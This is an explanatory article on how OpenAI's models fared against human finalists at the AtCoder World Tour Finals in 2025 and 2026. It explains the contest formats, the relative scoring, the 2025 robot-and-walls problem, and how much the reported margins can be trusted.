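# OpenAI against the human finalists at the AtCoder World Tour Finals, 2025 and 2026

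## The AtCoder finals and their two divisions

AtCoder, a Japanese website for programming contests, holds the AtCoder World Tour Finals (AWTF) in Tokyo every year. The finals have two divisions, and AtCoder invites twelve people to each. In the Heuristic Division, everyone works on a single open-ended optimisation problem, and better answers earn more points. In the Algorithm Division, contestants work on several problems, each of which needs a program that is exactly correct and fast.

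In July 2025 the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak won the Heuristic Division, narrowly beating an OpenAI model. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent (a model that works through a long task on its own) beat every human finalist in the Algorithm Division. It solved all five problems, including two that none of the humans solved, according to *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), an article in Timothy B. Lee's newsletter Understanding AI.

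The 2025 Heuristic final and the 2026 Algorithm final had different contestants and a different kind of problem. The two Heuristic finals are a better starting point for judging how far AI moved in a year. OpenAI also won the 2026 Heuristic Division, which ended a day before the Algorithm contest. Its Algorithm win can't be compared with an earlier result because it did not enter that division in 2025.

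### The two kinds of problem

A heuristic is a method that tends to find good answers but doesn't guarantee the best one. For example, a courier with twenty parcels might want the shortest route through all twenty addresses. Any order of stops is a valid answer, and its length is easy to measure, but finding the shortest is much harder. There are about 2.4 quintillion possible orders, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 77 years. Cleverer exact methods handle twenty stops easily, and often many more, but their running time can still grow extremely fast as stops are added. So the courier's software starts with a reasonable route, swaps two stops, keeps the swap if the route gets shorter, and repeats until time runs out. The result is usually good, though someone else may still find a shorter route.

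The courier's problem is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where a "yes" comes with evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Is there a round shorter than 100 kilometres?" is in NP because a computer can check a proposed round by adding up the distances. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, meaning that a fast exact method for it would give one for every problem in NP. A method is "fast" if its work grows no quicker than some fixed power of the size of the input, such as the square or cube. Nobody has found a fast exact method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

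AtCoder's own definition is looser and doesn't mention NP-hardness. Announcing one of the qualifying contests for the 2026 finals, AtCoder (2025) said only that entrants try to produce better answers where the best possible one is hard to find. In practice, nobody gets full marks. The winning program did better than the others in the room, but little can be inferred from its rank about how much better a program could be.

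Entrants submit a program that must handle many different inputs. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*, they may resubmit without penalty if they wait five minutes between submissions. The ranking they see during the contest is based on the provisional test, a small set of inputs. After the contest, AtCoder determines the final ranking by running each entrant's last valid submission on the system test, a larger set that shares no inputs with the provisional test.

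An everyday example of an Algorithm problem is finding the shortest drive between two addresses, as a satnav does. A given map has one shortest distance, and any other number is wrong. Edsger Dijkstra published a method in 1959 that finds the exact answer quickly, without trying every route. The courier's problem looks similar, but finding the best order in which to visit twenty addresses is NP-hard. Every problem in the Algorithm Division has a fast exact method, which the finalists have to work out, usually without a textbook method that fits.

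AtCoder judges these programs during the contest, and entrants earn a problem's points by solving it. AtCoder ranks entrants by total points and breaks ties by penalty, which is the time taken to reach that total plus five minutes for each wrong attempt. The five problems in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* were worth 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points, and OpenAI's system scored the maximum of 8,300.

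### How people qualify

AtCoder picks the finalists from a ranking that covers the previous calendar year. For the 2026 finals, it counted the 2025 AtCoder Grand Contests for the Algorithm Division and the 2025 AtCoder Heuristic Contests for the Heuristic Division. The top thirty in each contest earn "GP30" points, with 100 for first place, 75 for second, 60 for third and so on down to 1 for thirtieth. AtCoder invites the twelve people with the highest totals and pays for their flights and hotels.

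A win earns 100 points and a tenth place 26, so it takes four tenth places to overtake one win. Long heuristic contests count in full and short ones at half weight, so winning a short one is worth the same as coming fourth in a long one. AtCoder also scales up the totals of people who could not enter a contest because they helped to set it. Someone who earned 160 points from eight full-weight contests and helped to set two others would have a total of 160 ÷ 8 × 10 = 200.

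Finalists have to come to Tokyo, and when someone can't, the next person on the list moves up, so the field isn't exactly the year's top twelve. AtCoder's *【AWTF2026】Heuristic_English*, a page of player profiles, lists Heuristic finalists ranked 2nd to 13th, so the leader of the 2025 heuristic ranking was not among them. AtCoder's *【AWTF2026】Algorithm_English* includes Algorithm finalists ranked as low as 14th, but not the fifth-place player.

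The Algorithm finalists still included the leader of that ranking, Gennady Korotkevich of Belarus, who competes as "tourist". (The top human in the 2026 Algorithm final, "tour1st", is a different person, who listed China as their country.) The Heuristic field was less international, with eleven of its twelve members giving their country as Japan. "Every human finalist" therefore means twelve people who did very well in AtCoder's own contests over one year and could travel. They probably include many of the best in the world, but the finals don't test everyone in the world who might be good at this.

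Eight of the twelve Heuristic finalists whom AtCoder (2025) listed for the first contest returned for the second, which makes the two years easier to compare.

### OpenAI as sponsor and entrant

OpenAI's systems entered through an exhibition match rather than by qualifying through the ranking. The match is a "Humans vs AI" comparison that ranks them beside the human finalists. OpenAI also sponsored the finals in both years, so it helped pay for a contest in which it competed, which matters for judging how equal the terms were. Edwards (2025), in *Exhausted man defeats AI model in world coding championship*, thought the 2025 match might be the first time an AI model had competed directly against top human programmers at a major onsite world championship.

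Two months before the 2025 finals, an agent from the company Sakana AI had already come 21st in an ordinary AtCoder Heuristic Contest with 1,000 human participants, according to Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*. At the finals, an AI faced the people who usually win such contests.

Because the match is an exhibition, there are two sets of results. AtCoder's website for the 2025 contest, *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025), lists the ordinary and exhibition standings separately. This can cause confusion about who came second. The finalist terry_u16 lists "Runner-up at AWTF2025" in the AtCoder profiles, which is correct for the human ranking, but OpenAI's model was second in the exhibition.

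In 2026 AtCoder extended the match to both divisions and doubled the first prize to 1,000,000 yen. It also offered a "Humanity Prevails Award" of 600,000 yen to anyone who won a division and beat the AI. In the finalists' profiles, the Heuristic finalist nikaj gave "Not letting AI win" as an aim for the event, while the Algorithm finalist ksun48 wrote "Lose gracefully to LLMs" (large language models). Nobody earned the award. Understanding AI reported that the organisers gave OpenAI two "humanity surrenders" awards at the closing ceremony.

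AtCoder announced that from August 2026 it would also license its users' code, including past submissions, to AI companies as training data unless a user opts out. It said the programme was necessary to keep its contests free. The licensing gives AtCoder a financial interest in the AI industry, though nothing in the announcement suggested that this affected the finals.

### The four contests

| Contest | Date | Length | Problems | AI entrant | First place |
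|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic 2025 | 16 July 2025 | 10 hours | 1 | OpenAI model | Przemysław Dębiak |
| Algorithm 2025 | 17 July 2025 | 300 minutes | 5 | None | A human finalist |
| Heuristic 2026 | Probably 7–8 July 2026 | Two days with a night break | 1 | OpenAI agent | OpenAI |
| Algorithm 2026 | Probably 9 July 2026 | 420 minutes | 5 | OpenAI agent | OpenAI |

The 2026 dates of 7 to 9 July are an inference. Understanding AI gave only weekdays, reporting that the Heuristic contest ended on a Wednesday night and the Algorithm contest followed the next day. AtCoder accepted no Heuristic submissions during the night break, from 22:00 to 08:00. Both divisions ran longer than in 2025, so the two Heuristic finals were different tests.

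The table lists no AI entrant for the 2025 Algorithm Division because there was no exhibition match. OpenAI also sponsored that contest, and its good wishes to the contestants appear in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Algorithm*. The newsletter Understanding AI attributes the absence to OpenAI's models, which it says "weren't good enough to compete" in the division. There doesn't seem to be a public statement from OpenAI or AtCoder that confirms this.

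Statements from people at OpenAI point the same way. After the 2025 Heuristic final, a company spokesperson said that models like o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models at the time, ranked among the top 100 in coding and mathematics contests, according to PC Gamer's *Humanity has prevailed for now, says former OpenAI employee*. That ranking would be weak against a dozen of the best contestants. A year later, Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said during the Algorithm livestream that the company could not have solved most of the 2026 problems six months earlier, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026).

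OpenAI's models probably would not have won the 2025 Algorithm Division, but they may have been good enough to compete. The Decoder notes that later in 2025 an OpenAI system solved all twelve problems at the ICPC World Finals, the world championship for university teams, where programs must also give exact answers. Those problems differ from AtCoder's, and the system had a couple more months of development. Nobody tested OpenAI's models in the 2025 Algorithm Division, so there is no score from which to measure the improvement in that division.

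Dębiak, who competes as "Psyho" and used to work at OpenAI, is the only person to have finished ahead of the company in any of these matches. He was not a finalist in 2026, but he followed both contests closely and commented on them publicly, so some of the best-known verdicts on OpenAI's wins are his. In 2025 he finished ahead of the model and, most likely, eleven other people. AtCoder's list has twelve names including his, which leaves eleven if everyone on it competed. Understanding AI also gives eleven, though some accounts say ten.

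## Reading the 2025 Heuristic result

Dębiak's final score in the 2025 Heuristic Division was about 9.5% higher than that of OpenAI's model. AtCoder compares each program with the best result that any entrant achieved, so the percentage depends partly on how the other entrants did. It doesn't mean that Dębiak's program needed 9.5% fewer moves.

### The robots and the walls

The contest had one problem, AtCoder's *Group Commands and Wall Planning*. A 30 by 30 grid holds between 10 and 100 robots, and the aim is to steer each robot to its own destination using as few commands as possible in total.

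Before giving any commands, a program divides the robots into groups and may add any number of walls between neighbouring cells without penalty. It can't change the groups or walls later. A group command moves every robot in one group one cell up, down, left or right, while an individual command moves a single robot. Each counts as one command, however many robots move. A robot stays where it is if a wall or another robot is in the way. Within a group, the robots furthest forward move first, so a line of robots can advance without the ones at the back bumping into the ones in front.

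Walls are useful in this puzzle because they let a group command change the gaps between robots. On an empty grid, a group command shifts all of the group's robots by the same amount, so the gaps stay the same. If two robots start four cells apart and have to finish ten cells apart, group commands alone can't get both to their destinations unless something blocks one of them. The edge of the grid or another robot can sometimes do this, but a wall can do it anywhere.

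For example, suppose three robots in different rows have to move 3, 6 and 9 cells to the right. Moving them one at a time takes 18 commands. If they form a group, three group commands move the first robot to its destination, but a fourth would push it past. The program could then move the other two individually, with three more commands for one and six for the other, for a total of 12. If there were a wall just beyond the first robot's destination and another just beyond the second's, nine group commands would be enough, because each of those robots would stop at its wall while the others kept moving. Nine is also the minimum, since the third robot has to move nine cells and can move at most one per command.

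With many robots, shared commands can save much more but can also cause more complications. A wall stays in place for the whole run and blocks every robot that tries to cross it, including robots in other groups. A robot that has reached its destination can leave it again when its group gets a new command, and only its final position counts. One large group shares the most commands but creates the most conflicts like these.

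On a grid of this size, a random start and a random destination are about 20 cells apart on average, counting rows plus columns. Moving 100 robots individually would therefore take about 2,000 commands, ignoring walls and collisions. The only obvious lower limit is the longest journey any one robot must make, which is at most 58 cells if no walls are in the way. The best answer lies somewhere in that wide range, but there are far too many possibilities to check them all. Walls can go in 1,740 places, so the number of wall layouts alone has 524 digits.

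AtCoder generates the test cases at random. It draws the number of robots, their starting cells and their destinations, and then places zero, one or two long straight walls. Entrants had ten hours to write a program, which then had two seconds to solve each case. Like the humans, OpenAI's model wrote and improved a program that steered the robots.

### From commands to points

The absolute score for a test case is

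T + 100 × (sum of remaining distances),

where T is the number of commands and each remaining distance is how far a robot ends up from its destination, again counting rows plus columns. Lower is better. A program that brings every robot home in 300 commands scores 300. If it stops after 290 and leaves one robot a single cell short, it scores 390. Since one more command will usually move a robot one cell, it hardly ever pays to leave a robot short, and for a good program the absolute score is normally just the number of commands.

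AtCoder then turns this into a relative score, for which higher is better:

round(10⁹ × MIN / YOUR).

YOUR is the entrant's absolute score on the case, and MIN is the lowest absolute score any entrant achieved on it. The program with the lowest score gets a billion points. If the best program needed 200 commands, one that needed 250 gets 800 million. An entrant's total is the sum over all the cases, of which there are 50 in the provisional test and 2,000 in the system test.

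Dividing by the entrant's own score gives small and large cases the same weight. Suppose one program cuts a case with few robots from 50 commands to 45, while another cuts a crowded case from 400 to 390. The second program saves twice as many commands, but its relative score on the case rises by less than 3%, compared with 11% for the first (as long as neither sets a new minimum). During the contest, the page listing an entrant's submissions showed the sum of the absolute scores, which depends mostly on crowded cases, while the ranking used relative scores. An entrant who tried only to lower that sum could therefore be working on the wrong cases.

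MIN also makes the live ranking change in ways that would be strange in most contests. AtCoder uses only each entrant's latest submission and recalculates everyone's relative scores whenever a new one arrives. A contestant's total can fall even when they submit nothing, because somebody else has found a better answer on some of the cases. It can also rise if the person who held the best result replaces that program with a worse one.

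### What 9.5% means

Edwards gives the final scores from the system test. It had 2,000 cases worth up to a billion points each, so the maximum score was two trillion.

| Entrant | Final score | Average per case, out of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Przemysław Dębiak | 1,812,272,558,909 | 0.906 |
| OpenAI's model | 1,654,675,725,406 | 0.827 |

The averages are each total divided by two trillion. Dębiak's total was 1.095 times OpenAI's, hence "9.5% ahead". The same gap can be described as Dębiak leading by 7.9 points out of a possible 100, or as OpenAI being 8.7% behind.

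The totals don't show how the gap was spread across the 2,000 cases. If it was the same on every case, OpenAI's program needed about 329 commands wherever Dębiak's needed 300. But the final scores could have been identical if OpenAI's program had equalled Dębiak's on half the cases and needed about 21% more commands on the other half. Failures could also have contributed, because a program gets zero for a case if it exceeds the time limit or gives an illegal answer, and AtCoder warned entrants that programs tend to run several percent slower in the system test. OpenAI's program would have produced the whole gap by failing on about 174 cases and matching Dębiak's average on the rest. Nothing in the press reports suggests that this happened, and a difference spread over many cases seems more likely. The best place to check is probably the detailed standings, which AtCoder published both with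 and without OpenAI.

Dębiak's 0.906 doesn't mean 90.6% of a perfect answer either, since MIN is only the best result that somebody in the contest achieved.

The 0.906 means that Dębiak's program was far from winning every case. It lost about 188 of 2,000 possible points (counting a billion as one point). It could lose at most one point per case, so it must have missed the best result on at least 188 cases. The real number is probably much higher. If it was typically 15% short when it missed the best result, there would have been about 1,250 such cases. Dębiak won by doing well across the whole set, while other programs, perhaps including OpenAI's, beat his on many individual cases.

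### How a third entrant can change the order

Everyone's score depends on MIN, so a third program can reverse the ranking of two others even if their results stay the same. In a contest with two test cases, for example, entrant A might need 100 commands on the first and 200 on the second, while entrant B needs 120 and 160.

With only A and B competing, A has the best result on the first case and scores 1, while B scores 100/120, or 0.833. On the second case, B scores 1 and A scores 160/200, or 0.8. B therefore leads by 1.833 to 1.8.

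Then C joins with a program that does very badly on the first case, needing 400, and very well on the second, needing 80. A and B still earn the same from the first case. On the second, the minimum drops from 160 to 80, which halves what they earn, to 0.4 for A and 0.5 for B. B loses more because it had been earning more from that case.

| Entrant | Commands, case 1 | Commands, case 2 | Score without C | Score with C |
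|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 200 | 1.800 | 1.400 |
| B | 120 | 160 | 1.833 | 1.333 |
| C | 400 | 80 | – | 1.250 |

A now leads B because of C's result, even though C came last. A also needs 300 commands in total, compared with 280 for B, so a higher relative score doesn't guarantee fewer commands overall.

This probably didn't decide the match between Dębiak and OpenAI. To turn an OpenAI lead into a 9.5% lead for Dębiak, the other finalists would have had to do exceptionally well on the cases where OpenAI's program was stronger than Dębiak's, and not on the others. That is possible, since one program might suit crowded grids and another sparse ones, but the pattern would have to be strong across 2,000 cases.

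The size of the lead is less certain than the order. In the example, B leads A by about 2% before C is added and trails by about 5% afterwards. With different finalists, the same two 2025 programs might have been 7% or 12% apart. So the 9.5% lead isn't directly comparable with a percentage from the 2026 rematch, which had a different problem and a partly different field.

OpenAI's model was a third entrant in any comparison between two humans. Whenever it had the best result on a case, it lowered every human's score, but not necessarily by the same amount. The human finalists could therefore finish in a different order in the ordinary standings than in the exhibition standings. Dębiak's total in the ordinary standings must be at least as high as in the table above, since removing an entrant can never lower the minimum that the others have to match.

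### Was it luck?

Euronews (2025) reported that Dębiak's lead grew from 5.5% to 9.5%. The lower figure most likely comes from the provisional test, which had only 50 cases.

Chance could explain a change of this size. Suppose, as a guess for illustration, that the difference between the two programs typically varied by about 0.2 from one case to the next, on a scale where the best result is 1. The average difference over 50 cases would then have a standard error, or typical error from the random choice of cases, of about 0.03. A 5.5% lead is a difference of about 0.045 per case and a 9.5% lead is about 0.079, so the movement between them is close to what chance would produce. On the same assumption, a 5.5% lead on 50 cases is suggestive but not safe, and OpenAI still had a chance of winning when the contest closed.

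The final result is much more reliable. Even if the differences between the programs had varied as much as the scoring allows, the standard error over 2,000 cases would be about 0.022. Dębiak's lead of 0.079 per case is three and a half times that, and with more realistic variation it would be many times the standard error. His program was better than OpenAI's on this kind of puzzle, and a new set of 2,000 cases would almost certainly have given the same winner.

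AtCoder also guarded against suspicion that someone might choose convenient test cases afterwards, which was sensible because one of the entrants sponsored the contest. The problem statement included a SHA-256 hash, or short fingerprint, of the file of random seeds, the numbers from which the generator built the system test cases. Finding a different file with the same hash is practically impossible, so when AtCoder released the file after the contest, anyone could check that the seeds had not been changed.

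The 2,000 cases were all versions of a single puzzle, and each entrant had one attempt at writing a program for it. In another contest, with a scheduling or packing problem, the model might have come first or fifth. The result is strong evidence that Dębiak's program was better than the model's, but much weaker evidence that he was generally better at heuristic contests.

### The ten hours

The contest ran from 9 a.m. to 7 p.m. OpenAI's model took the lead early and, as Understanding AI reported, held it for most of the contest. According to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*, the model then briefly lost first place and won it back before Dębiak overtook it at the last moment. The model seems to have first lost the lead after about seven hours and may have regained it about an hour later.

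The model's early lead is impressive, but holding first place for seven hours doesn't mean it had the best ideas throughout. The live ranking counts only submitted programs, so a contestant who spends the morning on an ambitious approach and submits nothing will be at the bottom, however good the unfinished program is. A model can write a simple working program in minutes and then improve it, which helps early in a contest like this.

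The model's recovery is more informative. If it did retake the lead with only a couple of hours left, it was still finding improvements when one might have expected it to run out of useful changes. This is somewhat uncertain, because the live ranking used the small provisional test. In a close match, a third person's submission could also change the order, as C's did above, even if the new leader hadn't just improved.

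### How the programs may have worked

To help spectators understand the programs, AtCoder planned to include AI-generated explanations of submitted code, with English translations, in the livestream (atcoder_official, 2025, *AtCoder World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic Announcement*). However, AtCoder hasn't added a written solution to the contest's editorial page, and the press reports concentrated on the result, so it is hard to say what Dębiak did differently from the model.

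Many heuristic programs build on simulated annealing, which would be a natural method to try here, though it isn't clear that either Dębiak or OpenAI's model used it. takumi152's *AtCoder Heuristic First-step Vol.1 講義スライド(山登り法・焼きなまし法編)* (2025), a set of slides from an introductory AtCoder lecture, explains it by comparison with hill climbing. A hill-climbing program keeps only the changes that improve its solution, as the courier's software did when it shortened its delivery route. It gets stuck once every small change makes things worse, even if a much better solution exists further away.

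Simulated annealing uses the same loop, except that the program sometimes keeps a change that makes the score worse. In the usual version, the probability of keeping it is e^(−increase/temperature), where the increase is how much worse the score got and the temperature is a number the program lowers as it runs. At a temperature of 4, a change that adds two commands has a 61% chance of being kept. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance is about 2%. The program therefore accepts more of these changes early on, which lets it escape from mediocre solutions, and fewer towards the end.

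The robot puzzle is awkward for this method. When the courier's software swaps two stops, it only has to recalculate a few legs of the route. But adding one wall can change a robot's position from the third command onwards. That robot may then block another, and the program may have to replay the whole sequence to evaluate the change. This limits how many changes it can test in two seconds.

The choice of what to search over may therefore matter more than the search method. A program could choose the walls first and then search for good commands, or fix a list of group commands first and then search for walls that make those commands bring the robots to the right places. Scores might differ much more between two designs than between two versions of one design, and hours of fine-tuning might not close the gap. A 9.5% gap could come from a better design or from better tuning of a similar one,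 and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

### What people made of it

Dębiak wrote on X right after the contest, "Humanity has prevailed (for now!)". He later called the hype "kind of bizarre" and said he had never expected so many people to be interested in programming contests.

Edwards went further and wrote that the human ability to find unexpected approaches "remains unique" for now. This may have been true in July 2025, but the match isn't good evidence for it. Dębiak's higher score could have come from careful engineering, and one would have to compare the two programs to learn whether his contained an idea that the model had missed. The model also beat all the other human finalists, which is hard to explain if Dębiak won because people had an ability it lacked.

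OpenAI treated second place as a milestone. Its spokesperson told Edwards that, as far as the company knew, no AI model had previously finished in the top three of a premier coding or mathematics contest. The spokesperson also said that such contests test whether models can reason strategically, plan over long periods and improve their solutions by trial and error.

The claim about trial and error fits the contest well. Entrants could submit every five minutes, or about 120 times in ten hours, and AtCoder gave them the input generator, so they could make as many practice cases as they wanted. The claim about long-term planning is weaker, because an entrant with that much feedback can improve its score a lot through small changes, each of which it can check almost at once. This is different from ten hours of work where mistakes only show up at the end. Still, the model had to keep its program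 working and keep finding useful changes for ten hours, and The Decoder reported that it did so without human help.

The model's identity isn't entirely clear. AtCoder listed it as "OpenAIAHC", and The Decoder noted that OpenAI had not said which model it used. Edwards described it as a custom reasoning model "similar to o3", a phrase of Edwards's that doesn't appear in the spokesperson's published remarks. Understanding AI called it an internal OpenAI model trained to be especially strong at reasoning. Euronews wrote that Dębiak had beaten ChatGPT, which is misleading because the entrant was a special system, not the public chatbot. ChatGPT might have produced a much worse program if given the same problem that week.

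## Comparing the Heuristic finals of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI won the 2026 Heuristic Division by a wide margin, a year after narrowly losing it. Dębiak wrote in a comment quoted by Understanding AI that its system "completely demolished human competitors". The two Heuristic finals come closer to a controlled comparison than any other pair. But each had only one problem, and the problem was different in 2026, so some of the change in the result may come from the problem rather than the AI.

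### What stayed the same and what changed

AtCoder kept the basic rules, including the five-minute wait between submissions and the final ranking on unseen cases. Most other things changed.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Robots and walls | A new one, meant to favour people |
| Length | 10 hours | Two days |
| Night break | None | 22:00 to 08:00 |
| Human finalists | 12, including Dębiak | 12, eight of them from 2025, without Dębiak |
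| First prize | 500,000 yen | 1,000,000 yen |
| Second prize | 200,000 yen | 300,000 yen |
| Third prize | 100,000 yen | 100,000 yen |
| Extra prize for beating the AI | None | 600,000 yen |
| OpenAI's place | 2nd | 1st |

In a ten-hour contest, someone who picks a poor design in the morning has little time to start again. If the 2026 final also began at 9 a.m., entrants could submit for 13 hours on the first day and had most of a second day as well. The AI could use the extra time too, and the night break may not have affected both sides equally. Still, the human finalists had far longer than in 2025 and finished much further behind the AI.

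The returning finalists were strong. They included terry_u16, the human runner-up in 2025, and montplusa, who came fifth that year according to montplusa's own answer in AtCoder's *Heuristic Finalists*. nikaj probably came third in the same final, since nikaj's list of on-site results had gained a third place since the previous year. Dębiak was the most important absentee. He might have made the match closer, but he beat the 2025 model by less than 10%, and it is hard to believe that he would have been several times better than all of these people.

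A human winner who beat the AI would have received 1.6 million yen in total, including the "Humanity Prevails Award", whose name seems to echo Dębiak's post after the 2025 contest. The prizes gave the finalists more reason to try, but probably didn't affect the scores much, since people who reach a world final already have good reasons to do their best.

### A problem meant to favour people

The organisers chose a heuristic problem "designed to help humans succeed", according to Understanding AI. Its details are harder to establish than those of the robot puzzle, and it isn't clear which features were meant to help humans. The finalists' answers about the problems they like suggest some possibilities.

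Some heuristic problems depend mostly on one good idea, and others on steady improvement. In AtCoder's profiles, eijirou prefers problems that need "deep and natural observations", while bowwowforeach enjoys "simulated annealing speed-up battles", in which entrants compete to make a standard search method run faster. An organiser who wanted to help humans compete against a system that can test small changes all day would probably choose problems that depend on one good idea.

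An unfamiliar problem might also help the human finalists. A model learns from a huge number of existing programs and explanations, so it loses some of that advantage on a problem that resembles none of them. saharan's answer was "strange heuristic problems".

nikaj likes problems with low variance because they make testing faster. Suppose a change improves a program by 1% on average, but its effect typically varies by 10 percentage points from one case to the next. It takes about 400 cases before the average improvement is twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. If the effect varies by only 2 points, 16 cases are enough. A person can then find out quickly whether an idea works, and the ability to run huge numbers of tests is worth less.

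These are guesses about the organisers' intentions, and their choice may not have had the effect they wanted. A problem that depends on one good idea can also produce a very large gap, because an entrant who finds the idea does far better than everyone else. If the organisers chose such a problem, they may have improved people's chances of winning but also made a heavy defeat more likely. OpenAI's win is more impressive if the problem favoured people, but its margin isn't necessarily.

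### The 50 billion points

Posts on X gave OpenAI a score of 50 billion points, about four times that of the best human. This was most likely a provisional score under the 2025 system, in which each of the 50 provisional cases was worth up to a billion points. The maximum was therefore 50 billion, which an entrant could reach only by achieving or sharing the best result on every case.

It isn't certain that AtCoder used this system again, because its 2026 rules don't give the number of cases or the formula, which were in the problem statement in 2025. AtCoder could have scored each case against a fixed standard instead of against the best entrant, and 50 billion would then mean something different. But such a round number would be unlikely under most other systems, unless the posts rounded it.

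Dębiak's 1.8 trillion points in 2025 are not directly comparable with the 50 billion, because they came from the system test, which had 2,000 cases rather than 50. Scaled to 50 cases, his score would be about 45.3 billion and that of OpenAI's 2025 model about 41.4 billion.

Even on the same scale, each score depends on the other entrants in that year's contest, so the increase from 41.4 to 50, about a fifth, does not measure how much OpenAI improved.

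Once OpenAI's program had the best result on every case, its score also couldn't reflect any further improvement. If the program then halved the number of moves it needed, its score would stay at 50 billion while every human score fell by half.

The system-test scores would be a better measure of the margin, but they are unlikely to have put OpenAI's first place in doubt if it really led on all 50 provisional cases. If a human program had a 10% chance of beating OpenAI's on any given case, OpenAI would have had only about a 0.5% chance of leading on all 50. Its lead on every provisional case therefore suggests that human programs would rarely have beaten it on the unseen cases either.

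### What a fourfold gap would mean

If OpenAI had 50 billion points and the best human about 12.5 billion, the human averaged 0.25 per case, where the best result scores 1. The 2025 formula divides the best entrant's result by the entrant's own, so a score of 0.25 on a case means needing four times as many moves as the best entrant, such as 1,200 to OpenAI's 300. If the aim was instead to make something as large as possible, the division would presumably be reversed, and 0.25 would mean achieving a quarter as much.

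The gap could have varied from case to case. A human finalist's program would also average 0.25 if it used twice as many moves as OpenAI's on ten cases and a little over five times as many on the other forty.

If OpenAI's program had the best result on every case in 2026, though, each human's score depended only on their own results and the program's. In 2025, other entrants' results complicated the comparison.

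A fourfold gap between finalists on the robot puzzle would be very surprising. If the best program needed 400 commands for a crowded grid, a program four times worse would need 1,600, which isn't much better than moving 100 robots one at a time. Finalists don't usually write programs that bad. If the posts were right, the 2026 gap probably reflects how the problem measured success as well as the strength of the AI.

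Score ratios become large when the best possible result is close to zero. If the task is to arrange 1,000 items with as few misplaced as possible, a program that misplaces 10 has four times the relative score of one that misplaces 40, although the first gets 99% of the items right and the second 96%. Ratios also become large when gains build on each other. If two programs start level and one pulls ahead by another 10% at every step, it has about four times as much after 15 steps.

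A fourfold gap could therefore come from a modest or an enormous advantage, so we can't say the AI was "four times better" than people without knowing what the problem measured.

### A few more days

As a more intuitive measure, Dębiak told Understanding AI that he guessed people would need at least a few more days of work to match the AI's score. He stressed that the exact number was hard to predict.

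Time allows a rough comparison between the years because it doesn't depend on the scoring formula. In 2025 Dębiak needed almost the full ten hours to overtake the model. In 2026 two days weren't enough for any of the finalists, and Dębiak estimated that even twice as long might not have been. This is a large change, even if the new problem accounts for part of it.

He has good reasons to be cautious. Progress on a heuristic problem tends to be uneven. If a finalist's score against OpenAI's program rose from 0.25 to 0.30 in a day, the finalist would need another 14 days at that rate to draw level. But the next day's work might add only half as much, or a new idea might close most of the gap in an afternoon. Dębiak knows this kind of contest very well, but he wasn't one of the twelve finalists who had just spent two days on the problem.

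The estimate also treats the score of OpenAI's final program as fixed. With a few more days, the agent would presumably have improved its program too, so people might have matched its old score and still been behind.

### Did the AI lack creativity?

Edwards's 2025 view that only people could find unexpected approaches is harder to defend after the 2026 final. If the organisers chose a problem that rewards insight, the finalists had an unusually good opportunity to find such approaches, yet they lost heavily. The finalists are all good at tuning programs too, so a lead that would take days to close more likely came from better design than better tuning.

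The score doesn't show whether the design was original. The agent might have had an idea that none of the finalists had, or it might have tried many ordinary ideas and kept the best. The difference matters for Edwards's claim, which was about unexpected approaches, not winning. Otherwise it may matter less than it seems, since people also find good ideas by trying many bad ones.

An ordinary AtCoder contest held between the two finals provides more direct evidence. Sakana AI, whose agent had come 21st in such a contest shortly before the 2025 final, reported that its ALE-Agent won AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058 against 804 human participants. During the four-hour contest, the agent found a new algorithm that did better than the solution intended by the problem's setters, who had thought about the problem before anyone else saw it. Good human entrants sometimes do this too, so it doesn't show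 that the agent was more creative than people.

Sakana AI's win also makes it less likely that OpenAI's 2026 result was due to a favorable problem. Sakana's agent, which used several leading models, had already gone from a good result to first place on a different problem.

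## Reading the 2026 Algorithm result

OpenAI's agent won the 2026 Algorithm Division with 8,300 points, and the best human, tour1st, had 4,300. These scores are easier to interpret than the heuristic ones because AtCoder fixed the value of each problem in advance, so nobody's points depended on how anyone else did. Adding OpenAI to the standings moved every human down one place but couldn't change their scores or order.

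### Points and penalties

An entrant earns either all of a problem's points or none. A program scores zero if it gives a wrong answer to even one of AtCoder's test inputs or runs too slowly. AtCoder judges programs during the contest, so entrants know straight away whether they have the points, and no later system test can change the ranking.

Penalties separate entrants with the same score. If someone reaches their final score after 360 minutes with four wrong attempts, their penalty is 360 + 4 × 5 = 380 minutes. Someone who reached the same score at 375 minutes with no wrong attempts would rank higher.

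AtCoder counts only the time of a finalist's last successful submission, while the ICPC World Finals add up the times for all the problems a team solves. Three problems solved at 60, 200 and 360 minutes would count as 360 minutes at AtCoder but 620 at the ICPC, before adding any ICPC penalties for wrong attempts. An AtCoder finalist is therefore not penalized for starting with the hardest problem, and someone with no points after two hours may be in the middle of a 2,500-point problem.

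OpenAI's penalty did not affect its rank because nobody else had 8,300 points. If its system had needed all 420 minutes and made 100 wrong attempts, its penalty would have been 920 minutes and it would still have come first. Wrong attempts matter very little unless another entrant is likely to finish with the same score.

### What tour1st's score reveals

With these point values, a score of 4,300 can only come from solving both 900-point problems and one of the 2,500-point problems. The Decoder reported that no human solved C or E, so tour1st must have solved A, B and D.

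| Problem | Points | OpenAI's system | tour1st |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | Solved, probably within an hour | Solved |
| B | 900 | Solved, probably within an hour | Solved |
| C | 1,500 | Solved, probably within an hour | Not solved |
| D | 2,500 | Solved after about three hours | Solved |
| E | 2,500 | Solved last | Not solved |
| Total | | 8,300 | 4,300 |

This also means that tour1st solved every problem that any human solved. The pooled correct solutions of all twelve finalists would still have scored 4,300, so OpenAI's lead doesn't come from comparing it with one person at a time. The finalists might have done better working as a team, since they could have divided up the problems and shared unfinished ideas.

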